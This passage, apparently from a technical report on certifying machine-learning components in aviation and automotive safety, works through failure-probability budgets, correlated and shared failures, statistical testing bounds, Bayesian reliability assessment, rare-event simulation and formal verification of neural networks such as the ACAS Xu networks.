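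Daedalean's system ran at 6 frames per second, and its tracker dropped the runway after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how likely this is during a five-minute track, which is also 1,800 frames, if the network misses the runway in one frame in ten. If misses are independent across frames, the probability of losing the track at least once is about 0.016 with a limit of five consecutive misses, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a limit of ten. Raising the limit from five to ten therefore reduces the probability by a factor of 100,000 with no change in the network's miss rate.

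They assume independence for simplicity and state that a complete assessment would include correlations. Their measurements of a second network in the system suggest that correlations could matter. This network estimates the runway's geometry from the part of the image that contains the runway. On approaches from the training data, its errors stayed correlated for about 3 seconds (2.7 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the quantity estimated). Three seconds is 18 frames, so a run of ten misses would fit within that time.

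These measurements cover errors in geometry, not missed runways, so they cannot be used to correct the figure for the tracker. But suppose, at the opposite extreme, that misses came in solid blocks of three seconds. A five-minute track would contain 100 blocks, each missed with probability 0.1, so the tracker would lose the runway at least once on nearly every track. Depending on how misses are grouped, the same 10% miss rate can therefore mean a probability of losing the runway of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ or of nearly 1.

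Daedalean also ran a project with EASA that took the detection of other aircraft as its use case. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the project and covers how a network works with tracking software and how assurance levels are divided between a network and the components around it. Balduzzi and colleagues take from the report's 2021 edition the point that an error on one image may or may not persist across the similar images that follow. Errors persist when the scene is difficult. If the network's output jumps erratically between nearly identical images, the errors do not last, and a tracker copes well with them. Developers have to measure which kind of error their network produces.

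Some errors last much longer than three seconds. For one runway in Daedalean's validation data, the network's errors were consistently biased, probably because there was too little training data. Balduzzi and colleagues left this runway out of the error figures they used to simulate approaches because its bias would have shifted the estimated glide slope by a constant amount. Such an error persists through the approach and recurs on the next one, and averaging over frames does not remove it. A detector with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach might fail at random once in 10,000 approaches, or it might fail every time at one runway that receives one in 10,000 approaches. The second case is much worse for people who live near that runway's airport and fly often.

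Making the tracker tolerate more missed detections also carries a risk. While the network misses the runway, the system extrapolates the aircraft's position from earlier frames, and the project's fault tree lists an extrapolated position as a cause of wrong guidance. In the advisory version, an undetected loss of guidance is minor, but undetected wrong guidance is major. A setting that makes undetected loss rarer could make undetected wrong guidance more common, so engineers have to check both branches of the fault tree whenever they change it.

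### Which unit a reported figure has

Durand and colleagues estimate their detector's failure probability by simulation. They describe the operational domain with just two quantities, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and give each a probability distribution. An algorithm chooses informative combinations to test, estimates the boundary between success and failure, and weights the failures by how likely each combination is. For the sake of the example, they stop it after only 33 iterations, when the estimated failure probability is 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the requirement of 10⁻⁴.

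As a remedy, they suggest changing the detector's operational domain. They say the detector could meet the requirement if the aircraft activated it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Under their assumed distribution, about 18% of the positions lie further out, so the applicant would give up a modest part of the domain. The other guidance systems would have to cover that part, and the fault tree would need to reflect this.

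The requirement is per approach, but each simulated test uses one image from one position. During an approach, an aircraft passes through the whole range of distances, while its angle of descent changes much less. If the failing 0.58% of positions formed a band at long range, the detector would fail briefly on every approach. If they were all at unusually steep angles, it would fail on only a few approaches, perhaps throughout. The estimate would be the same in both cases, and in neither would it be the probability of failure per approach.

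*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier framework from Xwing, deals with part of this problem by setting several thresholds. For a network that detects other aircraft, it proposes maximum overall rates of missed aircraft and false alarms, with separate limits for particular weather, light and distances. The detector may perform worse in rare and less dangerous situations, but the applicant should be able to show that it works well when, for example, the other aircraft is very close. The separate limits prevent good results in easy conditions from making up for bad ones in dangerous conditions. The applicant still has to convert each rate into failures per encounter or per hour.

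Networks that estimate a quantity, such as a distance or an angle, need a further step, because their output is nearly always slightly or substantially wrong. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes a measure called the exceedance rate, which separates acceptable outputs from those beyond a set threshold. The thesis applies its process to a runway alignment system and proposes a global requirement, a local requirement and an operational tolerance. It leaves a failure probability per flight hour to future work.

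That last step needs more information than an exceedance rate provides. Suppose a network exceeds its tolerance on one output in a million and produces 36,000 outputs per hour of use. It produces an average of 0.036 bad outputs per hour of use, but these might be isolated and harmless, or they might occur in a long run on one flight out of many. An engineer needs to know which pattern to expect and how much of each flight hour the network is in use.

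### When the safeguards fail together

The example's budget multiplies three probabilities: 10⁻⁴ for the detector, 10⁻² for the monitor and 10⁻³ for the second channel. The product is 10⁻⁹ per approach only if the three failures are independent.

Suppose instead that 1% of the detector's failures come from conditions that also defeat the monitor and the second channel, such as low sun shining into every camera. These shared failures occur with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per approach. The other 99% matter only if both safeguards also fail independently, so they add only about 10⁻⁹.

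| | Per approach | Per flight hour, with two-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| All three failures independent | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% of detector failures shared by all three | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The second result is 500 times the limit for a catastrophic condition and also exceeds the limit for a hazardous one. A better monitor helps very little if it improves only on the failures that are not shared. To bring the rate of shared failures down to 10⁻⁹ per approach, the engineers would have to cut the share from 1% to 0.001% or make the detector a thousand times more reliable. They could hardly demonstrate a share of 0.001% by observation, because they would need to collect and examine hundreds of thousands of detector failures.

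The FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophic condition would also apply to the shared failures, however rare they were.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE report for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate neural network. Losing the steering data, or receiving hazardously misleading data from the combined set, would be catastrophic.

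Three cameras protect well against a cracked lens but less well against darkness. The network chosen for the study was trained on simulated images from morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. Its average squared error was four to six times as large on night images as in the other conditions, so if all three channels use this network, they all get worse at nightfall.

The system must raise an alert when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch networks that produce scattered answers, but it would miss three networks that make the same mistake, because their answers agree. The alert therefore does not justify multiplying the three channels' failure probabilities.

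A safeguard is more likely to be independent if it uses different information. Durand and colleagues check whether their detector's confidence score is high enough, whether the runway's corners form a plausible shape, whether the estimated position has jumped, and whether other navigation systems agree. A network that confidently reports a well-formed runway in the wrong place could pass the first two checks. Satellite navigation and radio landing beams do not depend on the camera image, so sun glare should not affect them. An engineer can defend a factor of 10⁻³ far more easily for a check against a radio beam than for one against a second camera.

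Balduzzi and colleagues likewise note that the self-landing version needs an independent monitor that cross-checks the system against other sensor data, to catch wrong guidance that would otherwise go undetected. Their geometry estimate combines several networks with the same structure, trained from different starting weights. This method assumes that the networks make dissimilar errors, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment should study and justify the differences.

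### A risk budget for emergency braking

Levy and Perl propose a formula for dividing a safety target among the conditions a network may meet. In their pedestrian-braking example, where the target δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula is:

P_total ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Each εᵢ is a condition that disturbs the image, P(failure | εᵢ) is the chance of failure under that condition, and ωᵢ is an exposure weight that estimates how often the car meets the condition. Levy and Perl use glare, which is frequent but brief; scratches on the lens, which are rarer but more harmful; and electronic noise from an ageing sensor, which is always present and so has a weight of 1. Rare conditions may then have a higher failure probability than common ones, much as in Xwing's framework for detecting aircraft. Levy and Perl present the case as a proof of concept and leave validation on a deployed system to future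 work.

The formula does not resolve the mismatch between the hourly target and the measurements, which are shares of altered images. The product would be a rate per hour only if the weight were a number of images per hour. Noise that is present all the time instead gets a weight of 1, which is a share of operating time, so the sum is a failure probability per image.

A camera that supplies 10 images a second supplies 36,000 an hour. If each image had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the expected number of failures would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 36,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To meet the target, the failure probability per image would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

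That would be too strict, though, because one misread image rarely prevents the car from braking, and most driving involves no emergency. It makes more sense to count emergencies:

failures per hour = emergencies per hour × Σ (share of emergencies in condition i × chance that braking fails in such an emergency)

Suppose a car meets one emergency in 1,000 hours of driving. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour then allows braking to fail in one emergency in a million. The developers could divide this allowance as follows:

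| Condition | Share of emergencies | Allowed chance that braking fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, no glare | 90% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Clean lens, glare | 9% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Scratched lens, with or without glare | 1% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 100% | | 10⁻⁶ |

The conditions in this table do not overlap, whereas those in the original formula do. Sensor noise is always present, so glare never occurs without it, and glare on a scratched lens may be much worse than either alone. Adding up separate results for noise, glare and scratches leaves out such combinations. Unlike the original method, the revised formula also counts pedestrians that the network misses in unaltered images.

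The allowed chances of failure are still per emergency, while the developers' tests measure error rates per image. To connect the two, the developers need to know how many images in a row the network can misread before the car brakes too late, and how often its errors last that long. The engineers of the runway detector needed the same kind of evidence.

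## How much testing a target demands

Suppose the runway detector fails on each approach with probability p, independently of other approaches. The probability that it completes n test approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5% for p = 10⁻⁴ and n = 30,000. A developer who sees no failures in 30,000 approaches can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴, because a worse detector would do this well less than 5% of the time.

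For any other limit p and confidence level C, set the chance of a lucky pass, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this zero-failure rule gives about 3/p tests for a confidence level of 0.95.

| Limit on p | Failure-free tests at C = 0.95 | At C = 0.99 | At C = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |
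| 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁹ |

The same arithmetic works for a constant failure rate, with hours in place of tests. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours at a confidence level of 0.95 and 9.2 billion at 0.9999.

Raising the confidence level from 0.95 to 0.9999 cuts the chance of passing a bad detector by a factor of 500, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000, but only triples the testing. Lowering the limit on p by a factor of 500 would take 500 times as much testing, and each tenfold improvement in reliability requires ten times as many tests.

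A manufacturer could plausibly run 30,000 approaches. At one approach per two-hour flight, that would take 60,000 flight hours, the working life of a single airliner in the earlier fleet example. The fleet's 2,000 aircraft fly a total of 120 million hours before they retire, so 3 billion failure-free hours would take 25 such fleets.

The tests must also be independent. The 30,000 approaches contain 54 million frames, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so they do not amount to 54 million tests. Published test sets are often far smaller than either number. Gariel and colleagues tested their aircraft detector on 379 images, though only to illustrate their framework, not to certify the model. Even if all 379 images had been independent and the detector had made no errors, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability would have been about 0.8%.

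### The cost of a failure

If the detector fails during the test, the developer needs a formula that allows for failures. The usual one is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound. After k failures in n tests, the upper limit on p is the value at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability exactly 1 − C:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C

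With k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. One failure in 30,000 approaches raises the 95% limit from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the detector misses its target. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 approaches, or 58% more.

The extra testing protects the applicant from having a good detector rejected. A detector that is better than required can still fail once by bad luck, and the zero-failure plan rejects such detectors surprisingly often. The next table lists several plans, each of which would show p ≤ 10⁻⁴ with confidence 0.95.

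| Failures allowed | Test approaches | Chance of passing if p is half the limit | Chance of passing if p is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

The developer has to choose the plan before testing starts. Suppose the developer begins with the zero-failure plan, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400 approaches. A detector exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

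Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, when engineers fix a fault after a failure, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. In the earlier example of an assessor with a uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229, and two raise it to 13,855.

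This advice is harder to apply to a neural network. Engineers usually fix a fault in ordinary code by changing a few lines, but retraining can change every weight, so the new detector may fail on approaches that the old one handled. The old detector's successes are therefore weak evidence about the new one, and it is safer to rerun the full test on fresh data.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Levy and Perl propose a different calculation for their target of 10⁻⁹ at confidence 0.99. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent values that all lie between 0 and 1. The chance that this average falls short of the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 1 − C gives:

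n = ln(1 / (1 − C)) / (2t²)

Under the Hoeffding formula, a developer who wants to conclude that p is at most 10⁻⁹ needs a margin t of 10⁻⁹, even if the tests produce no failures. That requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, compared with 4.6 × 10⁹ under the zero-failure rule. A computer that checked a million images per second would finish the zero-failure test in 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test in about 73,000 years.

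The gap comes from the square of t. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true mean, including one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. It doesn't account for the fact that nearly every result is the same when failures are very rare. Each tenfold reduction in the failure limit therefore requires a hundred times as many samples instead of ten times as many. Even for a limit of 10⁻⁴ at confidence 0.95, Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 million samples, when 30,000 would be enough.

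Levy and Perl's tool averages scores instead of counting failures, which is one reason to use an inequality for averages. But sharper inequalities for averages exist, and they give the same number as the zero-failure rule when every score is zero. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and may lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. At 10⁻⁹ the problem is more basic, because nobody could collect enough samples.

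### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to build or test it. Some bounds are calculated from a held-out test set. The Clopper–Pearson limit is one of these if the detector is frozen and its developers made no use of the test images. It applies equally well to networks of any size because it uses only the number of tests and failures.

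Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the bound unless developers control the process carefully. If they test M candidates and submit whichever passes, the chance that one passes despite missing the target may be up to M times as large as for a single candidate. To compensate, they can replace 1 − C with (1 − C)/M in the zero-failure rule. With 100 candidates, this raises the required number of approaches from 30,000 to about 76,000.

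That correction covers only candidates that the developers finalized before seeing any test results. If they study the failures and retrain, they need a new test set. Gariel and colleagues recommend that an independent party collect the certification data, or at least that the data come from separate flights.

The other kind of bound uses the training data and the network's capacity, meaning the range of different functions that its architecture can represent. It needs no held-out images, but it has to allow for the fact that training picked the network because it did well on those very images. The simplest version counts the possible networks:

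1. A network with W weights of b bits each can take at most 2^(bW) different forms.
2. Any one form with a failure probability above p would get all n training images right with probability less than (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The chance that at least one such form gets them all right is therefore less than 2^(bW) × (1 − p)ⁿ.
4. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives a limit on p of about (bW × ln 2 + ln(1 / (1 − C))) / n.

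For a network with a million 32-bit weights and a million training images, the upper limit on the probability of error is about 22, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To lower the limit to 10⁻⁴, the developers would need about 220 billion independent training images, and the network would have to get all of them right.

The limit is so loose because it covers every network the architecture allows, including those that memorise the training images. Refined bounds replace the count with a better measure of complexity. For example, if the trained network could be compressed to 100,000 bits under a scheme chosen in advance, the limit would fall to about 0.07. That would be meaningful, but still 700 times too high for the runway detector.

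Some refinements are misleading as well as loose. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), which Airbus Protect and two French partners wrote for the agency, reviews many of these bounds and lists misunderstanding them among the common pitfalls of development. Some measures are based on norms, which measure the overall size of a network's weights, on the theory that networks with small weights are simpler. The report notes that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, meaning that networks with better bounds tended to do worse on new data.

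One of the project's test cases, a system that finds damage on aircraft, had a target of 95% accuracy. A held-out test set can easily show whether a system meets that target. If the system made 15 errors on 500 independent images, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate would be just under 5%. For large networks, developers are much better off holding back test data than relying on bounds based on the network's capacity.

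### The argument that testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets aviation's strictest targets. Both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their argument concerned conventional software and runs as follows:

1. Life-critical systems may fail with a probability of only about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours.
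2. Because inputs arrive unpredictably, software failures in operation behave like random events. The simplest case is a constant failure probability per input. If the probability varies during a flight, testers have even more to estimate.
3. Testers who only supply inputs and check outputs have to run the software for about as long as it takes to fail. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. That is 1.14 million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.
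4. Removing bugs along the way does not shorten the wait enough. Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it has improved so far. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after one bug was fixed to 0.0008 after six. At ten inputs per second, the mission allows only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The model reached that level after 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.
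5. Redundancy helps only if the redundant versions fail independently, and testing cannot show that they do. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and vote. If they fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they fail together, it could be as high as 10⁻². To find out how often they fail together, testers have to wait for joint failures, which is the problem in step 3 again.

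Butler and Finelli conclude that authorities must either relax the requirement or give up on establishing it by experiment.

The third step is a variant of the zero-failure rule, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. The fifth has some experimental support. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. This step also applies to the runway detector's risk budget, which multiplies 10⁻⁴ for the detector by 10⁻² for the monitor and 10⁻³ for the second guidance channel. A test of 30,000 approaches can support the first factor, and shorter tests can support the other two. No feasible test can show that all three fail together only once in a billion approaches, so multiplying them has to be justified on physical grounds, such as the fact that glare doesn't affect a radio beam.

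Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and then sees the software run for some period without failing, one natural way of expressing that initial ignorance gives the software an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. A thousand hours without failure is therefore weak evidence that the software will survive the next million.

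An assessor could start with a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask what prior would let an assessor conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the software has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In their example, the assessor must already put that chance at 46% before any testing, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

They also considered other evidence, including reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining this evidence supports stronger claims, but they often still fall short of what real applications need by several orders of magnitude. One remedy they discuss is to design the system around the software so that the software doesn't need ultra-high reliability, which is the purpose of the runway detector's safeguards.

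Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. They see little use for the exception in flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second.

The runway detector may be closer to the exception if each whole approach counts as one input. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, and demonstrating that at confidence 0.95 takes 1.5 billion approaches without a failure. A computer cluster that simulated 1,000 approaches per second would complete them in 17 days.

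In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. This makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and evaluates the outputs correctly. A simulator would have to generate 1.5 billion independent approaches, with rare combinations of weather, light and runway in the right proportions. If it wrongly marked one failure in ten as a success, the test would understate p.

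Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a general limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on the claims anyone can support, though their earlier paper is often read that way. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget for testing.

### Starting from prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to reduce the testing needed by counting evidence gathered beforehand. Among the priors consistent with the assessor's partial beliefs, it uses the one that supports the claim least. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the assessor states only a probability θ that p is at most some engineering goal ε. This goal is stricter than the limit b that the assessor wants to claim.

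The worst prior then has two parts. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above b, where the component is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from a good one. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to C, which is now a degree of belief, gives a test length of about ln[C(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − C))] / (b − ε). The next table applies the formula to the runway detector, with a limit b of 10⁻⁴ per approach and a goal ε of 10⁻⁵.

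| Prior belief that p is at most 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free approaches for C = 0.95 | For C = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 30,000 | 92,100 |
| 0.5 | 32,700 | 102,300 |
| 0.9 | 8,300 | 77,900 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 51,300 |

A prior belief of 0.9 reduces the testing needed by nearly three quarters at C = 0.95, but by only 15% at C = 0.9999. An assessor who starts out 99% sure needs no tests to be 95% sure. This is logical, but it will not reassure a regulator who doubts the prior. Developers also cannot use the same images both to justify the prior and as test evidence.

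*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor checks each action the driving system proposes, many of which come from machine learning, and either allows it or intervenes. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the assessor is already 90% confident that the monitor errs on at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of decisions and wants to be 95% confident of a weaker limit, 10⁻⁹. The paper's theorem requires about 840 million failure-free decisions for this, compared with 3 billion under the zero-failure rule.

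That reduces the testing needed by a factor of 3.6, but it depends on being 90% sure of an even lower error rate before testing begins. Salako and Muhammad suggest supporting such beliefs with earlier test results, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems, and using formal methods to draw out experts' judgements. None of these seems able to establish an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a neural network. The method is more useful for a limit of 10⁻⁴, where earlier test campaigns could supply evidence.

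A single error can eliminate the saving in testing. The scenario also assumes that false alarms and missed dangers each have a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, since no real monitor is perfect. After one error of unknown type, the formulas require about 14 billion decisions in total before confidence returns to 95%, compared with 4.7 billion under the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses no prior. One error is strong evidence against this monitor being good because the assessor allowed for a good monitor that almost never errs.

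Recording the type of error raises the requirement to about 16 billion decisions. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two types of error combined, no number of further correct decisions is enough. The assessor's stated beliefs then allow for a good monitor that never raises false alarms, and a single false alarm shows that the monitor being tested is not that one. An assessor who logs only "one failure" would miss this and could approve the monitor too early. Salako and Muhammad warn that even a cautious analysis of coarse records can be dangerously optimistic.

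The calculations so far also assume that tests are independent, which is doubtful for successive decisions on one drive or successive approaches to one runway. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) replaces this assumption with the assessor's degrees of belief that the outcomes are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated, and finds the worst case consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite results of this kind showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Dropping the assumption makes the claim more credible but may require more testing.

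### Searching for rare failures

Most cases in ordinary testing are easy. Importance sampling tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in service and then corrects for the difference. If a condition is 100 times as common in the test as in service, each failure in that condition counts as a hundredth of a failure. Durand and colleagues used a related idea in their simulation, weighting each failing position by how likely an aircraft is to be there.

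Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs on 1 approach in 10,000, and the detector fails on one in ten of those approaches. These conditions then contribute 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability per approach. If the developers simulated 1,000 approaches under these conditions, they would see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the contribution to within about 10%. If they drew approaches at random from the whole operational domain, they would need about 10 million approaches to see that many failures under these conditions.

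Another rare-event method, often called splitting, reaches the failure in stages. The developers might first keep the 10% of simulated approaches with the largest position errors, then generate variations of these and keep the worst 10% of those. After nine such stages, they reach events with a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 simulations per stage, the estimate takes about 9,000 simulations, and under ideal conditions its standard error is about 30% of its value.

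Splitting works only if errors grow gradually towards failure as conditions get worse. A neural network's errors may not grow this way. Gariel and colleagues point out that the network's output can change suddenly between nearly identical images, so the worst 10% at one stage may not lead towards the failures that matter.

Both methods also need to know how often each condition occurs. In the example, if low sun on a wet runway really occurs on 1 approach in 1,000, its contribution is ten times the estimate, however many simulations the developers run. Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have used importance sampling in end-to-end tests of self-driving cars, but caution that such methods typically require validated simulation models or similarly detailed information. For an estimate of 10⁻⁹, the simulator would have to be accurate about events that nobody has observed.

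The large reductions in testing apply only to failures that the developers know where to look for. In the runway example, 1,000 approaches in low sun would not show whether the detector also fails on runways with freshly painted markings. Without a favourable prior, the developers would still need about 300,000 failure-free approaches drawn from the rest of the operational domain to show, with confidence 0.95, that all such unsuspected failures together occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ per approach.

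## Proofs about a network's behaviour

A test shows what the detector does with one input, whereas a formal proof shows what it does with every input in a stated region, including untested ones. For example, a proof might show that the label stays "runway" for all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel value. Such a proof involves no sampling, so it has no confidence level, and it holds however often each input occurs in service. It gives no information about images outside the region or about other properties of the detector's behaviour.

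A verifier is a program that searches for these proofs. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output lacks the property. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a property that holds.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose a small network has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x + y and the other computes x − y. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two results. This output must never exceed 2.5.

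1. **Pass ranges through the layers.** Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron gives a value between 0 and 2, and the output is at most 4. This proves nothing about 2.5. The limit is loose because the neurons cannot both reach 2: one needs y = 1 and the other needs y = −1.
2. **Pass straight lines through instead.** If z lies between −2 and 2, then replacing a negative z with zero gives at most z/2 + 1. Using this line for both neurons, the output is at most (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2, which is at most 3. The y terms cancel because the lines keep track of the shared input.
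3. **Split into cases.** If x + y is negative, the first neuron gives zero and the output is at most 2. If it isn't, the first neuron gives exactly x + y, but the line for the second still allows an output of 3. Splitting this case on the sign of x − y leaves an output of either 2x or x + y, and neither exceeds 2.

The output is therefore at most 2 for all infinitely many inputs, so the property holds. Step 2 is called linear bound propagation, and step 3 branch and bound. If the required maximum had been 1.5, the search would have ended with a counterexample, because x = y = 1 gives an output of 2.

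Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons may need as many as 2³⁰⁰. The bounds often show that a neuron's result never changes sign within the region, so the verifier doesn't have to split on it. A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons, for example by treating x below 0 and x above 0 separately. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for one that takes 3,072 pixel values.

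### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw tables for the ACAS X family at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily thinned table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

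The test case has 45 such networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights and other parameters. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Each of the five outputs is a score for one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

In 2017, a verifier called Reluplex checked early ACAS Xu networks against ten properties. Each property restricts the advice that a network may give in a particular region of encounters. Reluplex was the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. The checks that finished took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

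Current verifiers can complete all of them. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) applied four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, making 186 checks. With a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools settled every one, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

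A quarter of the checks failed on networks that researchers have studied for nearly a decade. A counterexample shows that at least one bad input exists, but not whether such inputs are common. The 139 proofs are conclusive within their regions, but a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in an encounter outside those properties.

Other researchers have studied what happens when an aircraft keeps following a network's advice as an encounter develops. Christensen and colleagues cite 2019 proofs that aircraft avoid each other when using HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical), two simplified, open-source relatives of the system.

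### How large a network the tools can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks in 24 groups. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Participants voted on which groups to include, so 94% is not a general success rate. The results for particular groups are more informative.

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs | Checks settled by the winning tool |
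|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generating camera images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying small photographs into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs affects how hard a network is to verify at least as much as the number of parameters does. The tool settled nearly every check on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, because only five input numbers could vary. It left a fifth of the checks undecided on much smaller networks that take a photograph as input.

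Another group in the competition uses networks trained to be easy to verify. One of them classifies small photographs into ten types and gets 83.5% of the test images right. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value could change the network's correct answer. Another 6.6% of the checks ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Even if all of those had ended in proofs, the figure would have been about 73%, far below 0.9999. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3% of the images.

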